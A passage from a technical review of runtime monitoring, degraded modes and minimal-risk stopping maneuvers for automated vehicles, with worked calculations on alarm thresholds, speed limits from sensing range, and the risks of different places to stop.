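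In a parking lot test, Aslam and colleagues put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no vehicle class. The car stopped once the box entered the safe zone. Stopping was sensible, but the monitor could not determine which network was right. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy alone does not solve this problem.

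The full design uses a majority vote and passes on only the objects that most networks confirm. If one of three networks detects a pedestrian that the other two miss, the vote removes that detection. Slowing down whenever any channel detects an obstacle in the car's path would be safer, even though it produces more false alarms.

Comparison also does not detect common-cause failures. If both networks miss the same truck, their agreement looks like confirmation. The parking lot test was qualitative, so it gives no rate for either kind of error.

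### Estimating whether a network is reliable

Unlike a failed lidar, a network produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Detection networks attach a confidence score to each object they find, and a monitor can treat low scores, or a wide spread between the outputs of several networks, as signs of uncertainty. This method misses errors made with high confidence, and it also fails when the network overlooks an object completely, because there is no detection to score.

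Out-of-distribution detection measures how unusual the input is. One method computes how far the image, or the network's internal activations, are from the training data, for example from the nearest training examples. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Either method produces a novelty score, and a score above a threshold triggers the switch to the fallback. Aslam and colleagues tested a monitor of this general kind with a person lying on the road. It flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After they retrained the perception network on the recorded scene, the network recognized the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

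However, an unfamiliar input is not necessarily one the network will get wrong. It may handle a strange-looking street well and miss a pedestrian on an ordinary one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured the difference on 2,693 everyday photographs, in which a detector found 64.3% of the people. Various monitors then rejected photographs, with thresholds set to wrongly reject about 5% of those the detector handled correctly. Three established out-of-distribution methods raised the share of people found in the accepted photographs only to about 65%.

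The researchers' own monitor raised this figure to 84.5%. They trained it on examples of the detector's failures, and it compared the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision network. The detector still missed about one person in six in the photographs that this monitor accepted. On drawings, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual images, the monitor's advantage nearly disappeared, averaging 34.2% against 32.8% for one of the out-of-distribution methods. Training on known failures therefore seems to help mostly with familiar kinds of images, though none of these tests used driving data.

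A monitor can also check consistency over time by comparing the object lists from successive frames and flagging objects that vanish, jump or change class implausibly. Ladkin recalls the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The system had sensed her, but its classification kept changing during the last five seconds. A consistency monitor could have treated those changes as a reason to brake. It would not help with the overturned truck if the network failed to detect it in every frame, because the object lists would then be consistent.

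Slow decline is even harder to detect. Hodge and colleagues describe how a sensor mounting may degrade and vibrate more, or rain may become heavier than the designers expected. The distribution of inputs, p(x), then changes while the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. The network's accuracy may fall slightly every week without any error signal, because the car has no correct answers to check against while it drives. The decline may take months to cross a threshold designed to catch sudden failures. If engineers regularly recalibrate the monitor on recent data, it will treat the decline as normal. A fixed reference would work better, such as the average distance at which the car first detects traffic signs whose positions are on its map.

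### An experiment with missed objects

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests a monitor for silent failures in a lidar network that detects road users, using nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. For each channel of the lidar network's internal activations, the monitor computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A second, small network uses these statistics from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that the lidar network is currently missing an object.

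In 918 of the 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 meters ahead and 5.5 meters to either side. A detection more than 3 meters from the object's true position counted as a miss. The researchers did not assess whether each miss mattered, so some of the 918 frames may not have been dangerous.

A standard measure of such monitors is the chance that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The monitor reached 0.704, up from 0.686 when it used single frames. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and therefore more high-scoring detections.

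Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also flags more good frames. The last column below follows from the frame counts.

| Bad frames caught | Bad frames missed | Good frames wrongly flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 20% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 75.9% | 18% |

If the monitor flagged frames at random, 15% of its alarms would be correct, so an alarm at the strictest setting carries very little information. At two frames per second, that setting would also produce more than one false alarm per second. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor is better suited to supporting other evidence than to raising alarms alone.

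### Setting the threshold

A monitor that operates the switch has to meet a much stricter standard. Suppose it checks perception ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and only one check in a million gives a false alarm. That is 0.036 false alarms per hour, or one every 28 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, covers 30,000 hours and has

30,000 × 0.036 = 1,080 needless fallbacks a day.

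To have only one a day, the fleet would need a monitor with about one false alarm per billion checks.

If each car also has one real perception failure per 1,000 hours, the fleet has 30 real failures a day. Even if the monitor detects all of them, fewer than 3% of its alarms are correct. Any remote staff handling these alarms would soon learn to expect false alarms, a problem Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue.

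The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that perception has failed, given the monitor's score. Let C_m be the cost of ignoring a real failure and C_f the cost of a needless fallback. If falling back prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f, which is the same as

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If ignoring a failure does 100 times as much harm as a needless fallback, the car should fall back once the probability of failure exceeds about 1%. Slowing down is less harmful than stopping, so the car can enter a slower, degraded mode at a lower probability. These thresholds work only if the monitor's score matches the real probability of failure, which developers can check only on failures they have data for.

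### Persistence tests and hysteresis

A persistence test ignores an alarm until it has lasted for several checks. If a poor monitor gives false alarms at random in one check out of 1,000, three false alarms in a row occur about once in a billion checks, and the fleet has only about one needless fallback a day. Waiting for the second and third checks adds 0.2 seconds, which uses up the whole 200-millisecond budget for a lidar fault.

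However, false alarms rarely occur at random, because whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose a false alarm starts once in every 1,000 checks and has a 50% chance of continuing at each further check. A quarter of them then last at least three checks, causing nine needless fallbacks per car per hour.

Persistence tests also suppress real warnings. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) measured this with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Its monitor combines signals from perception, prediction, planning and control to predict a collision within the next 3 seconds. In one set of 100 test runs where other vehicles cut in on a highway, 25 ended in a collision. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of safe frames, the monitor missed 53% of the frames that preceded a collision by 3 seconds or less.

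The monitor detected 81.3% of the collisions in advance when a single warning was enough, but 34.7% when it had to give ten consecutive warnings. The detection rate of SelfOracle, an older monitor that uses reconstruction errors in camera images, fell from 97.3% to 12.0%. The published frame counts imply about 20 frames per second, so ten warnings take about half a second. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from warnings that flicker on and off. At an intersection without protected turns, the new monitor still detected 72.1% of collisions under the ten-warning requirement.

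When three consecutive warnings were required, the highway warnings came an average of 2.3 seconds before the collision. In that time, a car braking at 6 meters per second squared slows from 30 to about 16 meters per second, which may be enough to avoid hitting a moving vehicle but not an overturned truck. The false-alarm rate of 5% of frames, or about one false alarm per second, is also far too high for triggering stops. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor missed 82% of the highway frames that preceded a collision.

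Brettin and colleagues warn that a car near an ODD boundary may switch rapidly between being inside and outside it. To prevent this, designers use hysteresis, setting one threshold for leaving the ODD and another for returning. If the ODD requires 150 meters of visibility, the car might declare an exit as soon as visibility drops below 150 meters, but wait until it rises above 200 meters to return to normal operation.

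Lowering the exit threshold to 130 meters of visibility would avoid some needless fallbacks but delay the necessary ones. If visibility fell by 5 meters every second, a car at 30 meters per second would travel 120 meters outside its ODD in the 4 seconds before the monitor reacted. An exit threshold of 170 meters would give the car 4 seconds of warning, but it would also trigger fallbacks in fog that the car could have handled.

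## Degraded modes between normal operation and a stop

When a monitor detects a problem, the car can sometimes keep driving within tighter limits instead of stopping. Suppose the highway car can detect a stationary obstacle 200 meters ahead when its main lidar works, but only 80 meters ahead with just its cameras and radar. If the lidar fails, the car can still drive safely, but not at 110 km/h.

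Engineers define a degraded mode by specifying which abilities remain, the restricted domain in which those abilities are enough, and the conditions for entering and leaving the mode. Here the car can still detect obstacles at 80 meters, so the restricted domain might be highways at up to 84 km/h. The car enters the mode when the lidar's data stop and leaves it after a workshop replaces the lidar. If fog had shortened the range instead, the car could return to normal operation by itself once visibility recovered.

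A speed limit alone would not be enough, because a car that kept below 84 km/h could still leave the highway and pull out onto a country road, where its remaining sensors might detect fast crossing traffic too late.

Engineers also use "graceful degradation" for a process inside the car's computers. *Predictable timing behavior of gracefully degrading automotive systems* (Weiss and Steinhorst, 2023) describes taking computing resources from non-critical tasks so that safety-critical ones can restart after a hardware failure. If all the driving software restarts in time, the car can drive as before and needs no restricted domain.

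### Speed and sensing range

A car should be able to stop within the distance d at which it reliably detects an obstacle. It travels v·t during its reaction time t, then needs v²/(2a) to stop if it brakes at a constant deceleration a:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

The highest permitted speed is therefore

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and moderate braking at 4 meters per second squared, the formula gives these limits:

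| Sensing range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 137 km/h |
| 120 m | 105 km/h |
| 80 m | 84 km/h |
| 40 m | 58 km/h |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so losing 60% of the range costs the car only 39% of its permitted speed.

At 30 meters per second, the car needs 127.5 meters to stop, so when the lidar fails it is going too fast to stop within an 80-meter range. Slowing to 84 km/h at a gentle 2 meters per second squared takes about 3.3 seconds and 88 meters. If the car has stored the last good lidar scan, it can use that scan to locate stationary objects up to 200 meters from where the lidar failed, which is far enough to cover the slowdown. The scan does not show anything that has moved onto the road since, such as a deer.

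The formula also treats the obstacle as stationary. A braking vehicle ahead needs some distance to stop too, so the car can follow it more closely than 80 meters, but the safe gap then depends on both vehicles' brakes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates gaps for two cars traveling at 90 km/h, assuming that the rear car keeps accelerating for half a second before it brakes. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 meters per second squared) and the rear car at no less than 0.6 g, the gap has to be 40.5 meters. If the rear car is on ice and can manage only 0.05 g, the gap grows to 695 meters. Slopes and worn brakes also change the result, as do bends, because a cornering car has less grip left for braking.

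Vehicles behind the car matter too. Cars driving at 130 km/h approach a car limited to 84 km/h at a relative speed of 46 km/h. The lower speed may be tolerable in a lane full of trucks but not in the passing lane.

Slowing down can make crossing a road more dangerous, because a car that takes longer to cross needs to see farther to the side. If the crossing takes 5 seconds, the car needs a view of 69 meters when traffic on that road moves at 50 km/h, and 139 meters when it moves at 100 km/h.

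The least certain number in the formula is d, because a learned detector's range depends on what it is detecting. It may detect a car at 80 meters but a pedestrian in dark clothes only at 50, which would lower the limit to 65 km/h. Engineers also have to measure d with the lidar switched off, since a network may perform poorly when a sensor is missing.

If a car traveling at 84 km/h first detects a pedestrian 50 meters away and brakes at 4 meters per second squared, it will still be moving at 56 km/h when it reaches the person. If it brakes at 8 meters per second squared, it will stop after 46 meters. Tests on dry roads could therefore hide an overestimated detection range, because hard braking would make up for the error until the road was wet.

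### From a failed part to a permitted maneuver

A car can also lose abilities other than forward range. Andreas Reschka, Marcus Nolte, Markus Maurer and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig use a graph to determine which abilities a given failure affects. Its nodes are activities such as keeping in lane, and its arrows link each activity to those it depends on. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) defines a skill as an activity the vehicle must carry out, and an ability as how well the vehicle can currently carry out that activity. Engineers draw the skill graph during development. Monitors in the running vehicle then assign a performance level to every node, which turns the skill graph into an ability graph.

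Nolte and colleagues use the example of an unmanned vehicle that protects road workers on the hard shoulder of a highway. It drives at no more than 10 km/h and follows the left lane marking, 80 to 100 meters behind a leading vehicle. Following the shoulder depends on lateral control, which depends on estimates of the vehicle's angle and distance to the marking. The vehicle must stay at least 0.28 meters from the marking so that it does not drift into traffic. From this, they derived a limit of 0.28 meters on how far the controller may overshoot.

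Suppose the controller overshoots by up to 0.10 meters and the distance estimate is off by up to 0.08 meters (both figures are invented). The total of 0.18 meters is acceptable. If heavy rain raises the estimation error to 0.20 meters, the total reaches 0.30 meters and the vehicle has to stop, even though no part has failed. At 10 km/h on a hard shoulder, stopping is always acceptable, so this vehicle hardly needs degraded modes.

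When combining performance levels, Nolte and colleagues weight the measurements and record what went into each combined value, so that the software does not merge correlated measurements as if they were independent. They describe finding meaningful measures as ongoing research. A weighted average is risky for essential activities because it can hide a failure. If steering scores 100% and obstacle detection 0%, the average with equal weights is 50%. Taking the lowest score would be safer, since the result would then be 0%.

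However, the lowest score is too strict when one part can replace another. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) distinguishes three kinds of dependence. A function depends strongly on a part if losing that part always makes the function fail, and weakly if the function fails only when other parts are lost too, such as a spare. The dependence is optional if the part improves the function but is not essential to it.

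With these dependencies in place, engineers can trace each failure through the graph and write a mode table. For the highway car, it might contain these rows:

| Failure | Effect on abilities | Permitted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Main lidar dead | Forward range falls from 200 to 80 m | Highways only, at up to 84 km/h |
| Rear sensors dead | No detection of vehicles approaching from behind | Stay in lane, plan for gentle braking |
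| Left sensors dead | No detection of traffic from the left | No lane changes to the left, no crossing of intersections |
| One steering motor weak | Less steering torque | Slower driving in bends |
| Object detector unreliable for unknown reasons | Range and accuracy unknown | Start an MRM |

The last row has no degraded mode because engineers cannot define a domain in which a detector of unknown ability is good enough. It is also the hardest row to trigger, since a detector's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is wrong. The monitors should therefore lower the detector's performance level in response to outside evidence, such as fog or a lost sensor, as well as the detector's own scores.

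A table like this can omit an ability that nobody put in the graph. In *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), experts sample scenarios from the ODD and then draw a separate graph for each maneuver. According to *How to Drive* (2024), no graph yet covered all the abilities that vehicles need on public roads. Updating the graphs by hand when the ODD changes also introduces errors. *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) proposes storing the experts' rules in a knowledge base from which software rebuilds the graphs after every change. This keeps the graphs consistent with one another, but the software cannot add a dependency that the experts never wrote down.

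### Restricting the ODD while driving

A fixed mode table lists responses in advance. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, instead proposed changing the car's own representation of its ODD during the trip. Colwell and colleagues presented the concept at a conference in 2018. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, summarize its four components, which would handle the failed lidar as follows:

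1. Health monitors report that the lidar has failed.
2. A manager calculates the restricted domain from what still works. It removes roads and speeds that require more than 80 meters of range.
3. A domain monitor compares the current situation with the restricted domain. At 110 km/h, the car is outside it.
4. A supervisor selects an operating mode. The car slows down and continues, or carries out an emergency maneuver if it cannot get back inside the domain.

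Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept. The 2018 version did not feed the restrictions into the software that plans the drive, leaving that for future work. Without that connection, the supervisor can switch modes, but the planner may keep proposing lane changes that the car can no longer make safely.

Nolte and colleagues want the planner to use this information directly. Let A_env be the actions that the surroundings permit and A_int those that the car's own condition permits. The planner may choose only from the actions in both sets:

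A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int.

They illustrate this with two automated cars that both want to drive straight across an intersection. One cannot detect anything behind it. It can still cross, but it should avoid braking harshly because another vehicle may be following closely. The other has no sensor coverage of one side and cannot detect traffic on one arm of the intersection, so it can only stop. On an empty highway, by contrast, the side view might hardly matter, while the rear view might be essential for changing lanes.

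Nolte and colleagues would still keep a separate fallback layer. Planning decisions can take seconds, which is too slow for a critical error.

### Micro-ODDs

Koopman and colleagues reached a similar idea by studying following distance. A car that always kept the gap required on an icy hill would be useless on a dry summer road, so they divide the ODD into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, each with narrow limits on conditions such as grip and slope. One might cover a fairly flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour. Engineers work out the worst case for each region separately, and software switches between regions as conditions change.

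A micro-ODD can include a fault as one of its conditions. For example, "dry highway, 80 meters of forward range" would be a degraded mode with its own proof of safety. Colwell starts with the full ODD and removes parts, whereas micro-ODDs let a developer start small. Koopman and colleagues suggest limiting a new vehicle to less than 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then adding faster regions as engineers validate them. Starting small is better for learned components because the vehicle doesn't operate in untested combinations of conditions until there is evidence that it can do so safely. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer, 2025) examines this step-by-step validation in micro-ODDs and counts crashes and safe stops as outcomes.

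The proof holds only if the car is in the region the software has selected. Koopman and colleagues accept this and confine the uncertainty to the choice of region, which can draw on prior knowledge. For example, near freezing, the car could switch to an icy region before a bridge even if no sensor has detected ice. They recommend separate regions only where the difference is observable and allows noticeably freer driving. Learned perception makes such differences hard to observe, for the same reason it complicates ODD monitoring.

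Switching regions can also create a hazard. Fraunhofer's *safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* points out that a gap that was safe under the old conditions may be too short under the new ones. By Koopman and colleagues' figures, a car at 90 km/h with at least 0.6 g of guaranteed braking may follow 40.5 meters behind a car that brakes at up to 1 g. If rain cuts the guaranteed braking to 0.4 g, the required gap grows to 70.3 meters. Dropping back by 30 meters takes 15 seconds at a speed difference of 2 meters per second, and braking sharply to open the gap faster would endanger the vehicle behind. The switch therefore has to start before the rain, if the forecast gives enough warning.

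### Which spare parts a degraded mode requires

The choice of degraded modes determines how much redundancy a car needs. Ferreira and Fallahi's 2026 proposal starts with the abilities that each set of ODD conditions requires. For each fault, the designer then chooses whether the car should keep driving or only stop, and that choice sets how much of each ability must remain. The car needs a spare sensor only if it would otherwise fall below that level.

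Their model gives each sensor a score q between 0 and 1 for each ability, reduced in bad weather, and combines the scores as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

Suppose the radar fails on a car with one forward camera, one lidar and one radar. On a clear day, the camera scores 0.40 for measuring relative speed and the lidar scores 0.55, which combine to 0.73. The table compares this result with the intact car's in the same weather. The thresholds are again 70% to keep driving and 50% to stop.

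| Conditions | Ability retained | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 73% | Keep driving |
| Night | 68% | Stop |
| Rain | 57% | Stop |
| Fog | 48% | Neither |

The sensor scores and the model's other inputs are invented, but the last row shows that a car's ODD depends on what the car can still do after a failure. If the car could not stop properly after losing its radar in fog, it should not drive in fog even with a working radar, unless it has a second one.

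For remotely driven vehicles, Brettin and colleagues start from the same principle, that a vehicle may operate only where it can still carry out an MRM after losing its connection. The principle should also apply to degraded modes. A car already driving without its lidar needs a way to stop if another part fails.

### Smooth declines and cliffs

A small failure can take away all of a system's remaining usefulness, even though "graceful" suggests a gradual loss. The highway car's permitted speed falls smoothly as its sensing range shrinks. But if the highway requires at least 60 km/h, the car is no longer allowed on it once the range drops below about 43 meters, and it cannot complete the trip.

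Shelton and Koopman describe an elevator that degrades more gracefully. Its controller stops at every floor by default, and a separate dispatcher signals which floors to skip. If the dispatcher fails, the elevator becomes slow but still takes everyone where they want to go, whereas few functions in a car have such a harmless default.

A system of n components, each either working or failed, has 2ⁿ possible combinations. One proposed measure of gracefulness is log₂(number of combinations in which the system still works) divided by n. It is 0 for a brittle system that needs every component, and about 1 for an ideal system that does something useful as long as any component works.

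The elevator in a ten-story building has 124 components and scores about 0.86 on this measure, although only about one in 143,000 combinations of working and failed components leaves it able to run. The score looks high because the measure is logarithmic. The count of combinations is also misleading because it gives a combination with 60 failed components the same weight as one with a single failure. Single failures are far more common, and the elevator survives 112 of the 124 possible ones. A designer would learn more by weighting each combination by its probability.

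The number of combinations is even larger for learned components. Shelton and Koopman assume fail-silent components, but a detector can also be partly impaired. With only three levels per component instead of two, 20 components have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

Grouping components by the ability they support makes the problem manageable. If 20 components feed five abilities with three levels each, there are 243 combinations, many of which lead to the same mode. But failures can interact, so engineers can't always combine two rows of the mode table by applying both. The failed lidar limits the car to 84 km/h, and the failed rear sensors require gentle braking. If gentle means 2 meters per second squared, the 80-meter range allows only 61 km/h, a limit that appears in neither row. (In a real emergency the car should still brake hard, since a person ahead is a more certain danger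 than a possible car behind.) Recalculating the limits from the remaining abilities, as in Colwell's approach, can catch such interactions if the engineers have modeled them.

### Finishing the trip or stopping

Automakers have reason to want degraded modes, because a car that can continue automated driving after a hardware failure gets its passengers to their destination and doesn't become a stationary vehicle in traffic. *Graceful Degradation Design Process for Autonomous Driving System* (Tsuchiya, Ishigooka et al., 2019) reports a demand for cars that do this if they still perform well enough.

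Whether continuing is also safer depends on the distance. Let R_stop be the risk of stopping here, R_end the risk of stopping at the destination, and h the risk that degraded driving adds per kilometer. Continuing is safer for a distance L if

h × L < R_stop − R_end.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stop in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash, parking at the destination has almost none, and degraded driving adds a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per kilometer. The car may then drive up to 100 kilometers before continuing becomes more dangerous than stopping. If it can stop on a hard shoulder, where the risk is only 1 in 100,000, the limit falls to 10 kilometers. The same fault may therefore justify driving on in a tunnel but stopping on a wide shoulder. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* calls for hierarchies of MRCs to suit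 different kinds of degradation.

A car can also lose its safety margin without losing any ability. Kröger and Brettin mention a car whose internal power supply has lost its redundancy. It drives as well as before, but the next power fault could disable it. They find that current rules do not specify how to handle such partial failures, so manufacturers have to set the limits themselves.

The strongest reason against finishing the trip in a degraded mode is that the fleet has little experience with it. A fleet that drives 30,000 hours a day and has one lidar failure per 10,000 hours will average three failures a day. If each affected car drives on for half an hour, the fleet gains 1.5 hours of experience in that mode per day, compared with 30,000 hours of normal driving. Rare mistakes by the learned components could go unnoticed for years. Simulation and tests with the lidar deliberately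 switched off can supply more data, but each additional mode needs its own data.

A manufacturer would therefore do better with a few cautious modes than with dozens of finely tuned ones. Finishing the trip makes sense after a clearly identified loss, such as a failed lidar, if the car's remaining tested capabilities are sufficient and it can still stop after another fault. If the object detector itself has become unreliable, nobody can estimate h, and the car should drive only as far as it must to reach an acceptable place to stop.

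## Stopping maneuvers: types, choice and planning

An MRM may just be braking in a straight line, or it may take a car across a lane of traffic to the hard shoulder. Safer places to stop usually take more driving to reach, but a car that has to stop may have lost some of its ability to drive.

ISO 23793 is the international standard for these maneuvers. Its first part, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), reserves the MRM for an ADS that can no longer perform the driving task. A temporary stop because of changing weather is not an MRM if the car is still inside its ODD. Once an MRM has started, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. The aim is to stop as safely as possible, not as quickly as possible, and the car may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a traffic lane.

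### Four places to stop

In a straight stop (type 1 in the standard), the car brakes without steering. This works well at low speed. A shuttle traveling at 20 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² stops within 4 meters. Even on a tight, 50-meter-radius bend, it would drift only about 15 centimeters from its path.

At 110 km/h, the same braking takes 112.5 meters. A car that went straight for that distance in a bend with a radius of 1,000 meters would end up 6.3 meters to the side, well outside its lane. On a straight road, a typical car has about 0.85 meters of room on each side, so it would leave the lane if its initial heading were off by half a degree.

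An in-lane stop, type 2, adds steering, so the car can follow the bend, but it still ends up stopped in traffic. The car must locate its lane, and where the painted markings are not visible, the standard also accepts other evidence of the lane boundary, such as crash barriers or the car's position on a digital map. This helps if the network that detects markings has failed.

A shoulder stop gets the car out of traffic but takes longer. From the middle lane, the highway car has to cross the right-hand lane first. Once it has slowed to 90 km/h, it needs about 350 meters and 18 seconds to stop on the shoulder, if each of the two sideways moves takes 5 seconds and it then brakes at 3 meters per second squared. Stopping in its lane would have taken 7.5 seconds. Kröger and Brettin warn that the shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from the same fleet, which could all need it at once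 if a fog bank takes them out of their ODD.

Driving on to a parking place or a highway exit is the most demanding option. An early proposal for the ISO standard listed five types of MRM, including stops in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane. The published version distinguishes only between stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. A parking area 5 kilometers away would take more than three and a half minutes to reach at 84 km/h, and a car that can drive there safely is still performing the driving task. Driving on is therefore closer to a degraded mode with a nearby destination than to an MRM.

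Part 1 sets requirements and test procedures only for straight and in-lane stops. The requirements cover speed, detection capability, acceleration, lateral control and the final position. One test checks the basic maneuver, and another checks whether a person can take over during it. Part 1 does not cover failure detection or the decision to start an MRM, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore pass both tests even if it had no way to detect that its object detector had stopped working.

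Part 2 will cover the shoulder stop, now called type 3. ISO registered Part 2 as a new project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still described it as a draft in August 2026.

### Comparing the risks

The best of these stops is the one with the lowest total risk, which is the risk of driving there plus the risk of standing there.

Suppose the highway car is in the middle lane and will stand for 20 minutes wherever it stops. The table gives invented figures for serious crashes per million stops.

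| Side view | Place | Getting there | Standing there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | In the lane | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Working | On the shoulder | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Blind on the right | In the lane | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Blind on the right | On the shoulder | 510 | 10 | 520 |

Stopping on the shoulder is about five times safer than stopping in the lane if the car's side view works, but stopping in the lane is about five times safer if the car can't detect vehicles on its right. The figure of 510 serious crashes per million stops consists of the ordinary 10 plus 500 caused by moving over without that view. The 500 assumes that another vehicle is in the way 5% of the time, that its driver fails to avoid the car in one case out of ten, and that one in ten of those collisions is serious.

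The result depends heavily on traffic, and also on the waiting time. If another vehicle were in the way less than 0.8% of the time, as on a nearly empty road at night, the shoulder would be the better choice even for the blind car. If both standing risks grow steadily with time, the shoulder would also be better once the blind car expected to stand for more than about 113 minutes. In practice, the risk of standing in the lane would probably fall once police had closed it, which favors staying there.

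A car with a learned side detector may be unable to tell whether the detector has failed. If q is the probability that it has, the total for the shoulder is 20 + 500q, which is less than 102 when q is below about 16%. A small probability of failure should therefore not keep the car in the middle lane. But if the detector has failed and the car's estimate of q stays close to zero, the car will move to the shoulder without working side detection.

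The comparison also depends on road type. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in the lane less critical on urban and rural roads, where traffic approaches a stopped car at a lower relative speed and drivers are more used to seeing one. They rank the options without measured values and note that better data could change the order.

A car can also revise its choice during the maneuver, and Part 1 of the standard covers changes from one type of MRM to another. If the car detects a broken-down truck on the shoulder after reaching the right-hand lane, it might drive past the truck before pulling over. If its steering is getting weaker, it may have to stop where it is.

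### A hierarchy of stops

A manufacturer can rank the possible stops and have the car use the best one its remaining abilities allow. Smith's essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society refers to an earlier proposal for such a ranking. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, addresses the related question of which stop suits which conditions.

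*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) treats the MRC as a means of keeping a vehicle inside its ODD, since a car that stops in time does not drive on into conditions it was not built for. According to Kröger and Brettin, the paper's hierarchy orders MRCs by how restrictive they are, and whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often the car performs MRMs, how risky the final position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

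These factors fit into one formula. If f is the number of MRMs per hour of driving, R the risk of getting to the stopping place, s the risk per minute of standing there and T the number of minutes until the car is moved, then

risk per hour of driving = f × (R + s × T).

Using the crash figures from the table, suppose one car has an oversensitive monitor and stops on the shoulder once every 100 hours, with a risk of 20 in a million per stop. A second car can only stop in its lane, with a risk of 102 in a million per stop, but does so once every 10,000 hours. Each of the first car's stops ends in a much better place, but per hour of driving they are about 20 times as dangerous as the second's, so an engineer who compared only the quality of each stop would choose the wrong car.

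On some stretches of road, such as a long bridge without a shoulder, every available stop may be too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding such places from the ODD, even if the ADS can drive there.

### Planning a stop as an optimization problem

An ordinary planner knows where the car is going, but a planner for stops also has to choose the destination. In *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2018), Svensson, Masson and colleagues formulated this as an optimal control problem, in which an algorithm looks for the sequence of control inputs with the lowest total cost. In general form, such a problem is to minimize

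J = ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(x(t), u(t)) dt + φ(x(T)).

Here x is the state of the car (its position, direction and speed), u is the steering and braking, and T is the time when the car stops. The car must obey the laws of motion, avoid obstacles and have zero speed at T. The running cost ℓ can represent the risk of getting to the stopping place, and the final cost φ the risk of standing there. If φ is high in a traffic lane and low on the shoulder, the solution balances the two risks as in the table.

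Svensson and colleagues solved their benchmark problem by dynamic programming. This method works backward from the possible end states. It assigns each state x the lowest cost V(x) at which the car can still come to rest:

V(x) = min over u of [cost of the next step + V(next state)].

The method finds the best stop on its grid of states, but 300 positions along the road, 40 across it, 20 directions and 30 speeds already make 7.2 million states, without accounting for how other vehicles move.

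Dynamic programming was too slow to use while driving, so the researchers' real-time planner selects from trajectories computed in advance. They kept the set small by using the particular properties of stopping maneuvers. They also proposed an architecture with monitoring to make the function dependable, and demonstrated the combination in a proof-of-concept simulation.

Precomputed trajectories suit a fallback because engineers can inspect every one before the car is sold. They cannot inspect the car's choice of trajectory in the same way, because it depends on what the car detects at the time. If perception misses a truck parked on the shoulder, the planner may select a trajectory that hits it.

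An electrical or electronic failure may leave the car unable to choose a stopping maneuver. *Realtime Global optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020) addresses arbitrary failures of this kind by having the car plan an emergency stop before anything fails and then carry it out without sensing its surroundings. The plan takes the surroundings into account, as Brettin and colleagues require of an MRM, but only as they were before the failure. Stopping from highway speed takes 7.5 seconds at moderate braking, which is long enough for another car to cut in.

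### Keeping a verified stop ready

A car can prepare for an emergency stop by never entering a situation from which it cannot stop safely. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff) describes a planner that always maintains an emergency maneuver for stopping without a collision. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) extends the idea so that the guarantee of safety has no time limit.

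Their method preserves an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the drive: the car is always following a trajectory that ends in a safe state and avoids every place that other road users could legally occupy. Let O(t) be all the places that others could occupy at time t. The collision-free states are

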